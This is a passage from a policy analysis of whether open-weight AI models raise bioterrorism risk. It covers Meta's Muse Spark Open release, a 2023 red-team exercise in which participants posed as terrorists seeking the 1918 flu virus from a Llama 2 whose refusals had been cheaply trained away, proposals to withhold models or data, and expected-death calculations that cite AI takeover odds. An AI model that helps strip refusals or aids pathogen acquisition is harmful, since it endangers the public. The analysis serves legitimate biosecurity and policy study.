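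Zuckerberg's 2026 argument is also in tension with his 2024 one. In 2024 he relied on institutions with more computing power to restrain dangerous individuals, but he now wants the balance to favour individuals. Both arguments could be right about different threats, but a change that makes it harder for a government to dominate its citizens may also make it harder for that government to stop a terrorist cell.

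Meta has only partly acted on the argument. Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models. In early September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The following month it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which is available only through the company's API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

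Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, cites Wang's explanation, reported by Bloomberg, that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this caution with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Customers can use Muse Wonder, so it is not secret in the ordinary sense, but Meta can still monitor their use and withdraw the model.

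### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October 2026, three days after launching Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with enough memory to hold the whole model. Hardware is therefore a smaller obstacle than the model's size suggests, and an attacker does not need to rent computers from a company that might notice the attack.

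The model had extra safety training before release. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's engineers, says the aim was to make it more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". That is the right aim for a model that people will run on their own. But the same post announces that Meta's open-source training software supports the model from the first day, which helps developers tune it to their needs and also helps anyone who wants to train away its refusals.

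As with any open-weight model, someone running a private copy of Muse Spark Open avoids the safeguards that sit outside the weights. In the April framework, these include message filters, usage limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. The seven companies that Meta names as hosts for Muse Spark Open could still apply some of these to their own customers. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta had advised developers to add their own safeguards and strictly limit which tools the model could use, but an attacker would ignore that advice.

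That leaves the trained refusals, which will probably stop some casual misuse. But a high refusal score on the unaltered model does not show whether they can stop an attacker who fine-tunes it.

Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met its thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card, a technical summary published with the weights, for detailed results. The announcement does not give a risk level before safeguards or mention tests on a version retrained for harm, like those OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. Meta had not published the full evaluation report when it released the weights, but said it would be available "soon".

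The delay matters because Meta cannot recall the weights if outsiders find a serious mistake in the report. In its April framework, Meta had promised to publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to update them when a closed model becomes an open one.

Under that framework, Meta could have justified the release by showing that Muse Spark 1.2 stayed below high risk even after training in dangerous subjects. That result would be surprising, since both earlier versions reached high risk in biology before safeguards, and the announcement does not mention removing any hazardous knowledge. Meta could also have shown that the model's refusals withstood an attacker able to retrain it. A third possibility is that Meta changed its requirements, since it assessed Muse Spark Open under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement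 does not explain which of these happened.

Meta could also defend the release by pointing to competing models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by quite some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones. Without it and another new American model, he writes, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. An attacker could already download several of those, so the marginal risk from Muse Spark Open may be small. But Lambert was comparing general performance. To establish whether that risk is small, Meta would have to compare how much the models could help with biology and hacking after fine-tuning.

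### Safety and money

Meta's commercial interests explain much of this history too. When Meta earned nothing from selling access to models, publishing Llama sacrificed little revenue and helped it gain influence. By 2026 it was selling access through an API and subscriptions to a coding product. If it published the weights of Muse Wonder, other companies could host the same model and compete for those customers. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that openness hurts closed providers' revenue, and this now applies, at least in part, to Meta.

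The return to open weights also makes commercial sense. Chinese companies had taken over most of the open-model market, and Meta wanted to distinguish itself from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kitson reports that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry, wants it to remain centred in the United States, and would be pleased if Chinese developers used Muse Spark Open. Meta can gain this influence with an older model while earning money from its newest one. The licence also protects some revenue by limiting the commercial terms, while letting many developers use the model for free.

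European law probably explains less. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Kitson notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks.

Meta's safety concerns may still be sincere. Its own tests found a high biological risk before safeguards, which is a good reason to keep a model on a monitored service. But the rule Wang described depends on a model's rank among Meta's own products, not on what the model can do, as a capability threshold would. Every model eventually stops being its company's most advanced, but that does not make it less dangerous.

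Muse Wonder will test how much misuse risk governs Meta's decisions to open its models. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after its hosted release, once it had stronger models to sell. If Meta is keeping Muse Wonder closed mainly because of what it could do for an attacker, having a newer flagship should not be enough reason to open it. Meta would need evidence that defences had improved, that attackers already had equally good models, or that the model's safeguards could survive fine-tuning.

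## The case for withholding models that could help make biological weapons

Biosecurity researchers who want developers to keep some weights private worry about models that could substantially help someone start a pandemic, because epidemics differ from most other attacks. These researchers rarely object to open models in general.

### How the argument runs

The damage from a bombing is limited by the attacker's supply of explosives, but a contagious pathogen makes more of itself. The number of deaths therefore depends little on the attacker's resources, and the only natural limit is the number of people the pathogen can reach. Defenders are also slow to respond. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) points out that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while developing and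 distributing countermeasures took over a year.

The world has been protected so far partly because few people have both the skill to make such a pathogen and the wish to use it. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, and presumably almost none of them want to hurt anyone. Other people have wanted to cause harm but lacked the skill. Kim gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and motivation that tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993 but used the wrong strain of the bacterium.

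AI could increase the number of people with the skill to start a pandemic. Suppose one person in a million would start one if able to, and that this is equally true of skilled biologists. Among 30,000 people with the skill, the chance that at least one would do it is about 3%. If AI gave the skill to three million people, the chance would be about 95%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and an AI model cannot give anyone a laboratory or manual skill. But the calculation shows why these researchers worry about the number of capable people even though nearly all of them are harmless.

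Lack of equipment and practical skill is a separate obstacle, though it may be shrinking. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) notes that machines can do a growing share of laboratory work and that researchers can pay to use some of them remotely. Kim points to an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas that police and the FBI raided in January 2026, about three years after authorities first learned that a similar operation in California might have links to the city. This is good evidence that an illegal laboratory can escape notice for years, but Kim does not report that anyone there was making a weapon.

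A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control its further training, monitor its users or recall it. The developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data as a precaution. According to the Johns Hopkins Center, less than a month after Evo's release in 2024, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This work wasn't alarming, because gene therapies use these shells, but it showed that other people could reverse the developers' decision.

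The last step in the argument is that the benefits of many ordinary releases might not make up for a single pandemic, even though most open models do some good and no catastrophic harm. Gopal and colleagues compare models that could help cause a pandemic to nuclear reactors. Societies do not let everyone experiment with reactors, even though wider experimentation might lead to better designs.

A commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* prefers a comparison with the internet, which few people would heavily restrict even though it has made terrorism easier. The internet and nuclear reactor comparisons differ mainly in how much people would lose under restrictions. People can buy a reactor's electricity without owning the reactor, and they may likewise be able to use a model through a hosted service without downloading it. They would lose privacy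 and the freedom to modify the model. Those losses matter, but they are much smaller than losing the internet.

The argument also needs a minimum probability. If any chance of a pandemic, however small, were enough to block a release, the same reasoning would count against biology textbooks. The researchers avoid this by confining their case to models that would help substantially, so they need a way to tell which models those are.

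### The 2023 exercise at MIT

Gopal and colleagues tried to demonstrate the danger with an experiment. They wanted to know whether publishing weights would help malicious people use future, more capable models to kill on a huge scale. Those models did not exist yet, so the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 as a stand-in. The group's senior member was Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk. He has also worked with Anthropic on evaluations, as he discloses in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025).

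The organisers of the exercise recruited 17 people through professional networks in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. For one to three hours, the participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one that other developers had trained not to refuse, and could also search the web. The organisers chose the 1918 virus because modern flu strains have given people some immunity to it, so it would probably not cause a severe pandemic today.

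The organisers told participants to be open about their murderous intentions. They reasoned that even an imperfectly protected model would refuse such blatant requests, and so behave like a future model with excellent safeguards. The ordinary Llama 2 almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

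Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. They accepted that unrestricted access to existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

The main objection is that the exercise had no group using only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues criticised this gap, and the Johns Hopkins Center, which shares many of Gopal and colleagues' worries, also noted it. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical review of the biological citations in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models, found that the best evidence cited was statements from Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest depended on one experiment without a control group.

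Gopal and colleagues answer that they never claimed the model provided information people could not get elsewhere. People constantly ask AI models about things they could look up, because a model explains unfamiliar ideas and saves them from searching many pages. If an attack seems more feasible, more people may attempt it.

A model could plausibly add to the danger in this way, but testing that still requires a control group. If the model's advantage is speed and ease, people with only the internet should make less progress in the same few hours, and a comparison would show how much less. The organisers checked that the altered model could supply the information participants had missed, but the organisers already knew what to ask. They had also trained the model further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

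The exercise gives much better support to their claim that refusals offer little protection in a published model. The control was the ordinary Llama 2, which had cost Meta an estimated $5 million in computing to train. Other people had removed its refusals for about $200. Gopal and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker could easily get past the refusals, but not that the attacker would gain much by doing so.

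Researchers have since run trials with control groups. According to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, SecureBio spent much of 2025 building tests of whether a model expands people's harmful abilities rather than whether it knows biology. The difference matters more now that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 has outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

### Withholding whole models

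Gopal and colleagues think developers must avoid publishing dangerous weights, but they propose liability and mandatory insurance rather than a ban. They want lawmakers to set a level of deaths or economic damage above which a developer would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe, even if a stranger had altered and used the model or someone had stolen the weights. The insurance would cost more for models with greater biological abilities, so publishing a model with no such abilities would cost little.

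The plan follows the liability rules for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner pays for the damage it causes regardless of fault. It would spare officials from deciding which models are too dangerous, but insurers would have to judge the danger instead, with no past AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a premium.

The Johns Hopkins Center is concerned about models that make it substantially easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced pathogens that could start a pandemic. It asked the government to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access to a model exceed the benefits. Vaccine developers might still need such a model, but the center points out that a good reason to give some people access doesn't justify giving it to everyone.

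In March 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the public evidence suggested that existing language models did not substantially help with planning biological attacks. It did not want immediate restrictions, but it asked the US government to prepare narrow export controls, which can cover software as well as physical goods, in case later models did. The center's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), sent to the US AI Safety Institute that December, asked for guidelines on sharing the weights of biological models with worrying capabilities.

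*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Kim's 2026 policy framework, sets out four levels of intervention for the United States if open-weight models might help someone build a biological weapon. A cautious American company cannot solve this problem by itself, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. The first three levels depend on the US government concluding that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk, for example after standardised tests of their dangerous abilities. Kim hopes that better safeguards will make the interventions unnecessary, and accepts that many readers will worry less about unlikely catastrophes.

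It is unclear how the government would reach that conclusion. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review will not produce the evidence Kim's framework needs.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes several kinds of access to replace the choice between open and closed models. It argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain free for anyone to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the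 model in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without getting the weights. The report also raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

Letting credentialed researchers download the weights is the least secure of these arrangements. Meta at first gave its original LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and the weights leaked within weeks. One careless researcher can make the weights public, whereas a sandbox keeps the only copies under the developer's control. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the sandbox is much safer, though it rules out private use and some kinds of modification.

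The European proposal also reverses the advocates' burden of proof by placing it on developers. Özcan and colleagues would have them open a model only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. The Johns Hopkins Center's test is less demanding because it would restrict a model only if the risks outweighed the benefits.

### Withholding only the dangerous knowledge

Some researchers would control certain data so that developers could publish more models safely. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, several of whom are also at Johns Hopkins, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and have no restrictions. The highest level would cover data from which an AI system could learn what makes a potential pandemic virus more contagious, more harmful or better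 at evading immunity than its natural form.

Approved researchers could run their programs on the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment, and only results that passed a check could leave. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing then saves lives.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data can limit a model's abilities. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, again left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. It improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it on the missing type of data. Leaving the data out of one model therefore achieves little if an attacker can get them elsewhere and add them, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control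 access to the data. If such controls worked, developers would have less reason to fear publishing the weights.

Bloomfield and colleagues' plan assumes that dangerous abilities depend on scarce experimental results. They acknowledge that several models can already predict how well viruses will thrive using only genetic sequences, and that they would have to revise its levels if models could generalise well enough from those sequences.

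The plan also does little about chatbots that explain published science. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios that the concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Gopal and colleagues, by contrast, were worried about general-purpose chatbots of that kind. The two concerns are now harder to separate because scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and agents (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*).

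For chatbots, the closest equivalent is data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training. Kim considers it promising but unproven at scale. Filtering requires a developer to decide what knowledge to withhold from everyone, and some dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a category of requests that models should refuse from the public but answer for verified researchers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot separate those two groups, so filtering out the knowledge would also deny it to people working on vaccines.

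### What the researchers concede and what they still have to show

The researchers concede several points. The Johns Hopkins Center says openness brings significant benefits, including to public health, and accepts marginal risk as a proper measure. Özcan and colleagues say that many existing models may count as low-risk under a credible standard. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, by a colleague of Kim's, acknowledges that people in the field are still working out how much danger existing models pose.

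*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* supports some limits on access but warns that blanket or permanent limits could concentrate power and make society less resilient. It favors giving defenders access first.

Gopal and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the scientific literature did not yet describe a virus particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if someone released it, except smallpox, which is largely out of terrorists' reach. If that is still true, a model that only explains published work may help someone carry out a serious attack without making a global pandemic likely. The worst outcomes would require a new scientific discovery or a model that can help design a pathogen. The researchers' case for withholding models is therefore stronger for those that can do original biology than for those that can only explain published work.

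Advocates of withholding a particular model need to show that its marginal risk is substantial and that its help would carry over into the laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Center itself notes that making a competent plan is quite different from having the skills and resources to carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo's mistake suggests that missing knowledge can stop a well-funded group, but it does not show how many other obstacles the group would have met if someone had corrected the mistake.

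Finally, withholding has to keep the ability away from attackers long enough to matter. The Johns Hopkins Center shares the advocates' concern about alternatives, and told officials to ask whether equally dangerous models would be available from sources they could not control. A developer that withholds the first such model may gain only months before a competitor publishes another. That delay helps only if governments and companies use it to improve defences such as the screening of DNA orders.

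## Comparing expected deaths with expected benefits

The case for withholding a model depends on how much its release would raise the chance of a pandemic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), shortly after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He concluded that publishing the weights of a model with that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, but might still be worthwhile. His view that release might be worthwhile depends on the danger of misaligned AI, which the misuse-only assumption excludes.

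### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

The figure is an expected value, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. AI-assisted pandemics would kill nobody in most years and millions in a rare year.

Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models of this kind would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million), less than a third of his total of 100,000. To reach that total with pandemics the size of COVID-19, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% per year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years.

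He could also reach it with a smaller chance if some of the pandemics were much worse. Suppose the added chance is 0.15%, and nine in ten of the resulting pandemics kill 30 million people each while one in ten kills 400 million. The average is 67 million deaths, and the expected toll is again about 100,000 a year. Greenblatt does not spell out his calculation, but he says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, which means a few enormous events account for much of the total. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States.

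Greenblatt valued each of these deaths at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage a pandemic does. That makes the expected cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of a world economy of about $100 trillion. To offset this cost, open weights would have to add that much to world output beyond what the same model would add through a hosted service, and Greenblatt doubted that they would.

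Vasco Grilo, replying to Greenblatt, calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's estimate of another 100,000 deaths a year would increase that by about 4%. That is still a great many deaths, but Greenblatt is not predicting that AI will become the main cause of epidemics.

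### Why he might accept those deaths

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through takeover and other causes. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open access caused 100,000 deaths, it would offset those deaths by reducing the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

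He thinks open weights could lower the risk of an AI takeover in two ways. Researchers outside the AI companies could freely retrain the models and study their inner workings, which would help them learn to align AI. More people would also see what AI can do and take its dangers seriously. His argument holds even if the effect is tiny, but it is hard to check because nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in the risk of a takeover.

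One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Greenblatt also posted the essay, doubted the research benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping its largest one private. Greenblatt replied that researchers would use bigger models as the tools improved, but he thought there was a substantial chance of further open releases "basically not mattering".

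He did not recommend release, because the deaths would be a great harm and the benefit is uncertain. He would consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority. But he advised people worried about a takeover not to campaign against release.

### What changes when misuse is the only catastrophic risk

If there is no takeover to prevent, Greenblatt's main reason for tolerating the deaths no longer applies. He says that releases at this level seem harmful overall if they do not help with larger problems later. A small part of the awareness benefit remains, because he thinks public understanding of AI would also make it harder for people to use AI to stage a coup. Such a coup would be a form of misuse, but he does not estimate how much open models would reduce the risk.

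The assumption also weakens some of his reasons for withholding stronger models. He thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Both abilities are most worrying if the AI has goals of its own. Under the misuse-only assumption they still add risk, but less of it, because a criminal might use a self-copying model and faster AI research would bring other dangerous abilities sooner.

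Greenblatt says he might come to favour publishing highly capable models if misalignment "seemed basically resolved", depending on the danger from biological weapons. He also thinks the deaths would probably not be worth accepting if society were going to handle all future AI risks well. These views can be reconciled if solving misalignment leaves other problems that open models could reduce, such as a few companies or governments holding too much power, though he does not develop that argument.

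If misuse is the only catastrophic risk, the tentative case for releasing a model that helps amateurs make known pathogens becomes a case against releasing it. For a much stronger model, the assumption removes some objections to release, but not the biological one. Greenblatt expects the biological danger to grow sharply once models can speed up research into new weapons, and the assumption doesn't make that less likely.

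### Other forecasts of the added risk

When Grilo asked about formal models of the risk, Greenblatt said he knew of some based on expert surveys but thought they were not yet public. Later that year, Righetti published a detailed model of attacks by individuals or very small groups in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for the research nonprofit GovAI. Righetti estimated how many people could make a virus, how many would evade the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often a released virus would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

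He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helped them plan an attack. This raised the number of people able to make a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. At $8.75 million a life, a figure based on US government guidance, the extra 12,000 deaths cost about $100 billion, the bottom of Greenblatt's range.

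Those 12,000 deaths may understate how many AI help would add, because Righetti's headline figures are medians. Half of his simulations gave more than 14,000 deaths, and the highest 5% gave more than 305,000. A developer comparing average harms with average benefits needs the mean, which those extreme results raise. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common when uncertain numbers are multiplied together, the mean is about four times the median. AI help would then add around 50,000 deaths a year, which is half of Greenblatt's estimate instead of an eighth.

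Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's model and gave slightly lower estimates than his. They had read his draft first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his.

Two surveys collected forecasts from larger groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under various assumptions about AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 people answered a similar question before and after learning the results of a laboratory trial.

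| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance with substantial AI help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

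The estimates in the last column assume different amounts of help from AI. The institute's experts imagined that AI let half of non-experts make influenza, while Parry and colleagues' respondents imagined a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at key laboratory tasks. Even so, the added risk is between 0.4 and 0.95 percentage points in every row. Greenblatt's added chance is lower, but he counted only pandemics on the scale of COVID-19.

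These forecasts mostly compare a world with dangerous AI help to one without it, which is not quite the choice between open and closed weights. The institute came closer when it asked experts what would happen if governments required frontier models to be closed and well protected against misuse, and also made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. Because they considered both measures together, the forecast does not show how much of the reduction would come from keeping weights private.

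Conditional forecasts like these may also be too high. The same experts put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median forecast was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that AI models from mid-2025 had not significantly helped novices in the trial.

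Respondents to Parry and colleagues' first survey also disagreed widely, with the middle half of forecasts spanning a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. In late 2025, the crowd estimate in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was higher, at a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major epidemic before 2030. That is about 1.7% a year, but the estimate also covers epidemics among animals and plants.

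Forecasts of the worst pandemics support Greenblatt's concern about the tail. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses expert predictions about engineered pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity. These imply that the yearly risk will be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030. Since each such pandemic would kill at least 80 million people, the increase adds more than 130,000 expected deaths a year. Open-weight AI would account for only part of this increase, which reflects technological progress of every kind.

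### What openness is worth

Most estimates of AI's economic value don't isolate the benefit of openness, because people would get much of that value from closed models too. Nagle and Yue (2025) came closer in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* by studying prices and use on OpenRouter, a service through which businesses can buy access to many companies' models. Closed models cost six times as much on average but handled 80% of the traffic, even though customers could often have used an open model that was both cheaper and better.

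Nagle and Yue calculated that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching in those cases. Other methods gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. The benefit people were already getting from open models was much smaller, as their users would have lost $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones.

Even the $24.8 billion is only a quarter of the low end of Greenblatt's range, and it overstates the benefit in some respects. According to MIT Sloan, it leaves out the cost of switching. Some of the saving would also come out of closed developers' profits, so society would gain less than customers would. And the figure is for open models in general, so if a developer withheld one dangerous model, customers could still save money with the others.

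In other respects the estimate is too low. Nagle and Yue did not count the value of fine-tuning or of the knowledge that spreads when developers publish their work, and they think these could be worth more than the savings. They also left out models that people run on their own machines, so the estimate misses much of the benefit to a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere. The price gap between closed and open models was still wide in July 2026. For the same amount of generated text, leading closed models cost $12 to $30 and the open ones the lab used cost $0.87 to $4.40, according to CUNY AI Lab's *Running on Open Weights*. The market is also growing. If spending on AI models grew to about four times its 2025 level and the same proportion was saved, the savings would reach $100 billion a year.

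A developer's profits are a poor substitute for these figures. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the model's owner, so companies must be publishing weights for longer-term reasons. Those reasons may explain the releases, but they don't show how much the public gains.

### The break-even condition

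These pieces fit into a short formula. A release breaks even when

B = p × D × V

where B is the yearly benefit of open weights over hosted access, p is the yearly chance of a pandemic that the release adds, D is the average number of deaths in such a pandemic, and V is the value of preventing one death, including the wider damage. If B is larger than the right-hand side, the benefits outweigh the expected biological harm. B should include any lives that openness saves, for instance through faster medical research, valued at the same V.

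This worked example treats Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths as a 0.33% chance of 30 million deaths. It values each life at $3 million, near the geometric midpoint of his range, and uses Nagle and Yue's $25 billion for the benefit. The expected cost is $300 billion a year, twelve times the benefit. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Expected yearly cost across that range | Value at which the release breaks even |
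| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added yearly chance of a pandemic (p) | 0.33% | 0.01% to 1% | $9 billion to $900 billion | 0.03% |
| Average deaths (D) | 30 million | 1 million to 67 million | $10 billion to $670 billion | 2.5 million |
| Value per life (V) | $3 million | $1 million to $10 million | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $250,000 |
| Benefit of openness (B) | $25 billion | $0.35 billion to $48 billion | $300 billion (unchanged) | $300 billion |

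The inputs are multiplied together, so a single input would have to change by a factor of twelve to change the answer. The value placed on a life could not plausibly change that much. The benefit could, but only if the gains that Nagle and Yue did not measure are many times larger than those they did, or if the market grows enormously.

Righetti's lower average death toll, about 2.5 million, does not reverse the result when paired with his higher added chance of an epidemic, 0.9%. Together they give about 22,500 expected deaths, or $67 billion, which is still more than the benefit. The two estimates belong together because he counted epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, and smaller epidemics are more likely. With his published median of 12,000 deaths and a value of $1 million per life, the cost falls to $12 billion, which is less than the benefit.

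The comparison depends most on how much releasing the model adds to the chance of a pandemic. Past epidemics give some guide to how many people a pandemic might kill, but there is almost no record for estimating how often people would use AI to start one. If a model gives attackers no practical help, the added chance is zero and even a small benefit justifies release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the number of attacks a year, multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm if it does. AI can raise the first two numbers. If it doubles the number of attacks and triples their success rate, successful attacks become six times as common. An attacker may have several ways past an obstacle, such as different suppliers of the same material, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the chance of success.

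In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only the share of science graduates who could make a virus rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share who would try rose to one in a million. Because the two shares multiply, raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore much easier to believe if AI makes biological attacks more attractive as well as easier.

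### Would there be enough attackers, and enough warning?

Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that having few potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but said his probabilities were low enough to require only a few slightly competent attempts. A different commenter thought 0.1% was too low, but neither commenter offered an alternative estimate.

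Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten challenges the heavy tail more strongly. He notes that most bioterrorists fail and that the median attack by people not working for a government has killed nobody. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the early signs would be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He thinks governments would then panic and restrict open models before anything worse happened. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

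His argument works better for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, than for contagious viruses. If attackers using a virus became somewhat more competent, the results could go straight from failure to a pandemic. A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded.

Reducing the added chance directly would be more dependable than waiting for a warning. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data from a model's training data could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of it, at least until AI can help design new weapons. In the worked example, a threefold cut from filtering and a fourfold cut from screening would together bring the release to break-even. A filtered model would keep nearly all of its value to businesses, which have little use for virology. The developer can do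 the filtering itself, but screening depends on governments and DNA suppliers, and a developer that releases the model before they act accepts the higher risk for everyone.

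## What the added risk is measured against

How much a release adds to the chance of a pandemic depends on the baseline it is compared with, meaning the situation without the release. Developers can choose among several baselines, and their choice can determine whether a model looks dangerous or harmless.

### One model, four baselines

Suppose a small group without expert training attempts a harmful laboratory project. The success rates here are invented. With web search and textbooks, the group has a 2% chance of success. The best closed model raises this only to 4%, because its filters block most of the dangerous help and its developer closes the group's accounts. The best open model already released, with its refusals trained away, gives the group a 9% chance. A developer is deciding whether to publish a new model that would give the group a 10% chance.

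The remaining baseline is a world in which no developer releases another model of this kind. Nobody can recall the existing open model, so the group's chance stays at 9%. Suppose the chance reaches 30% in two years if developers keep publishing better models.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Success rate with release | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search and textbooks | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
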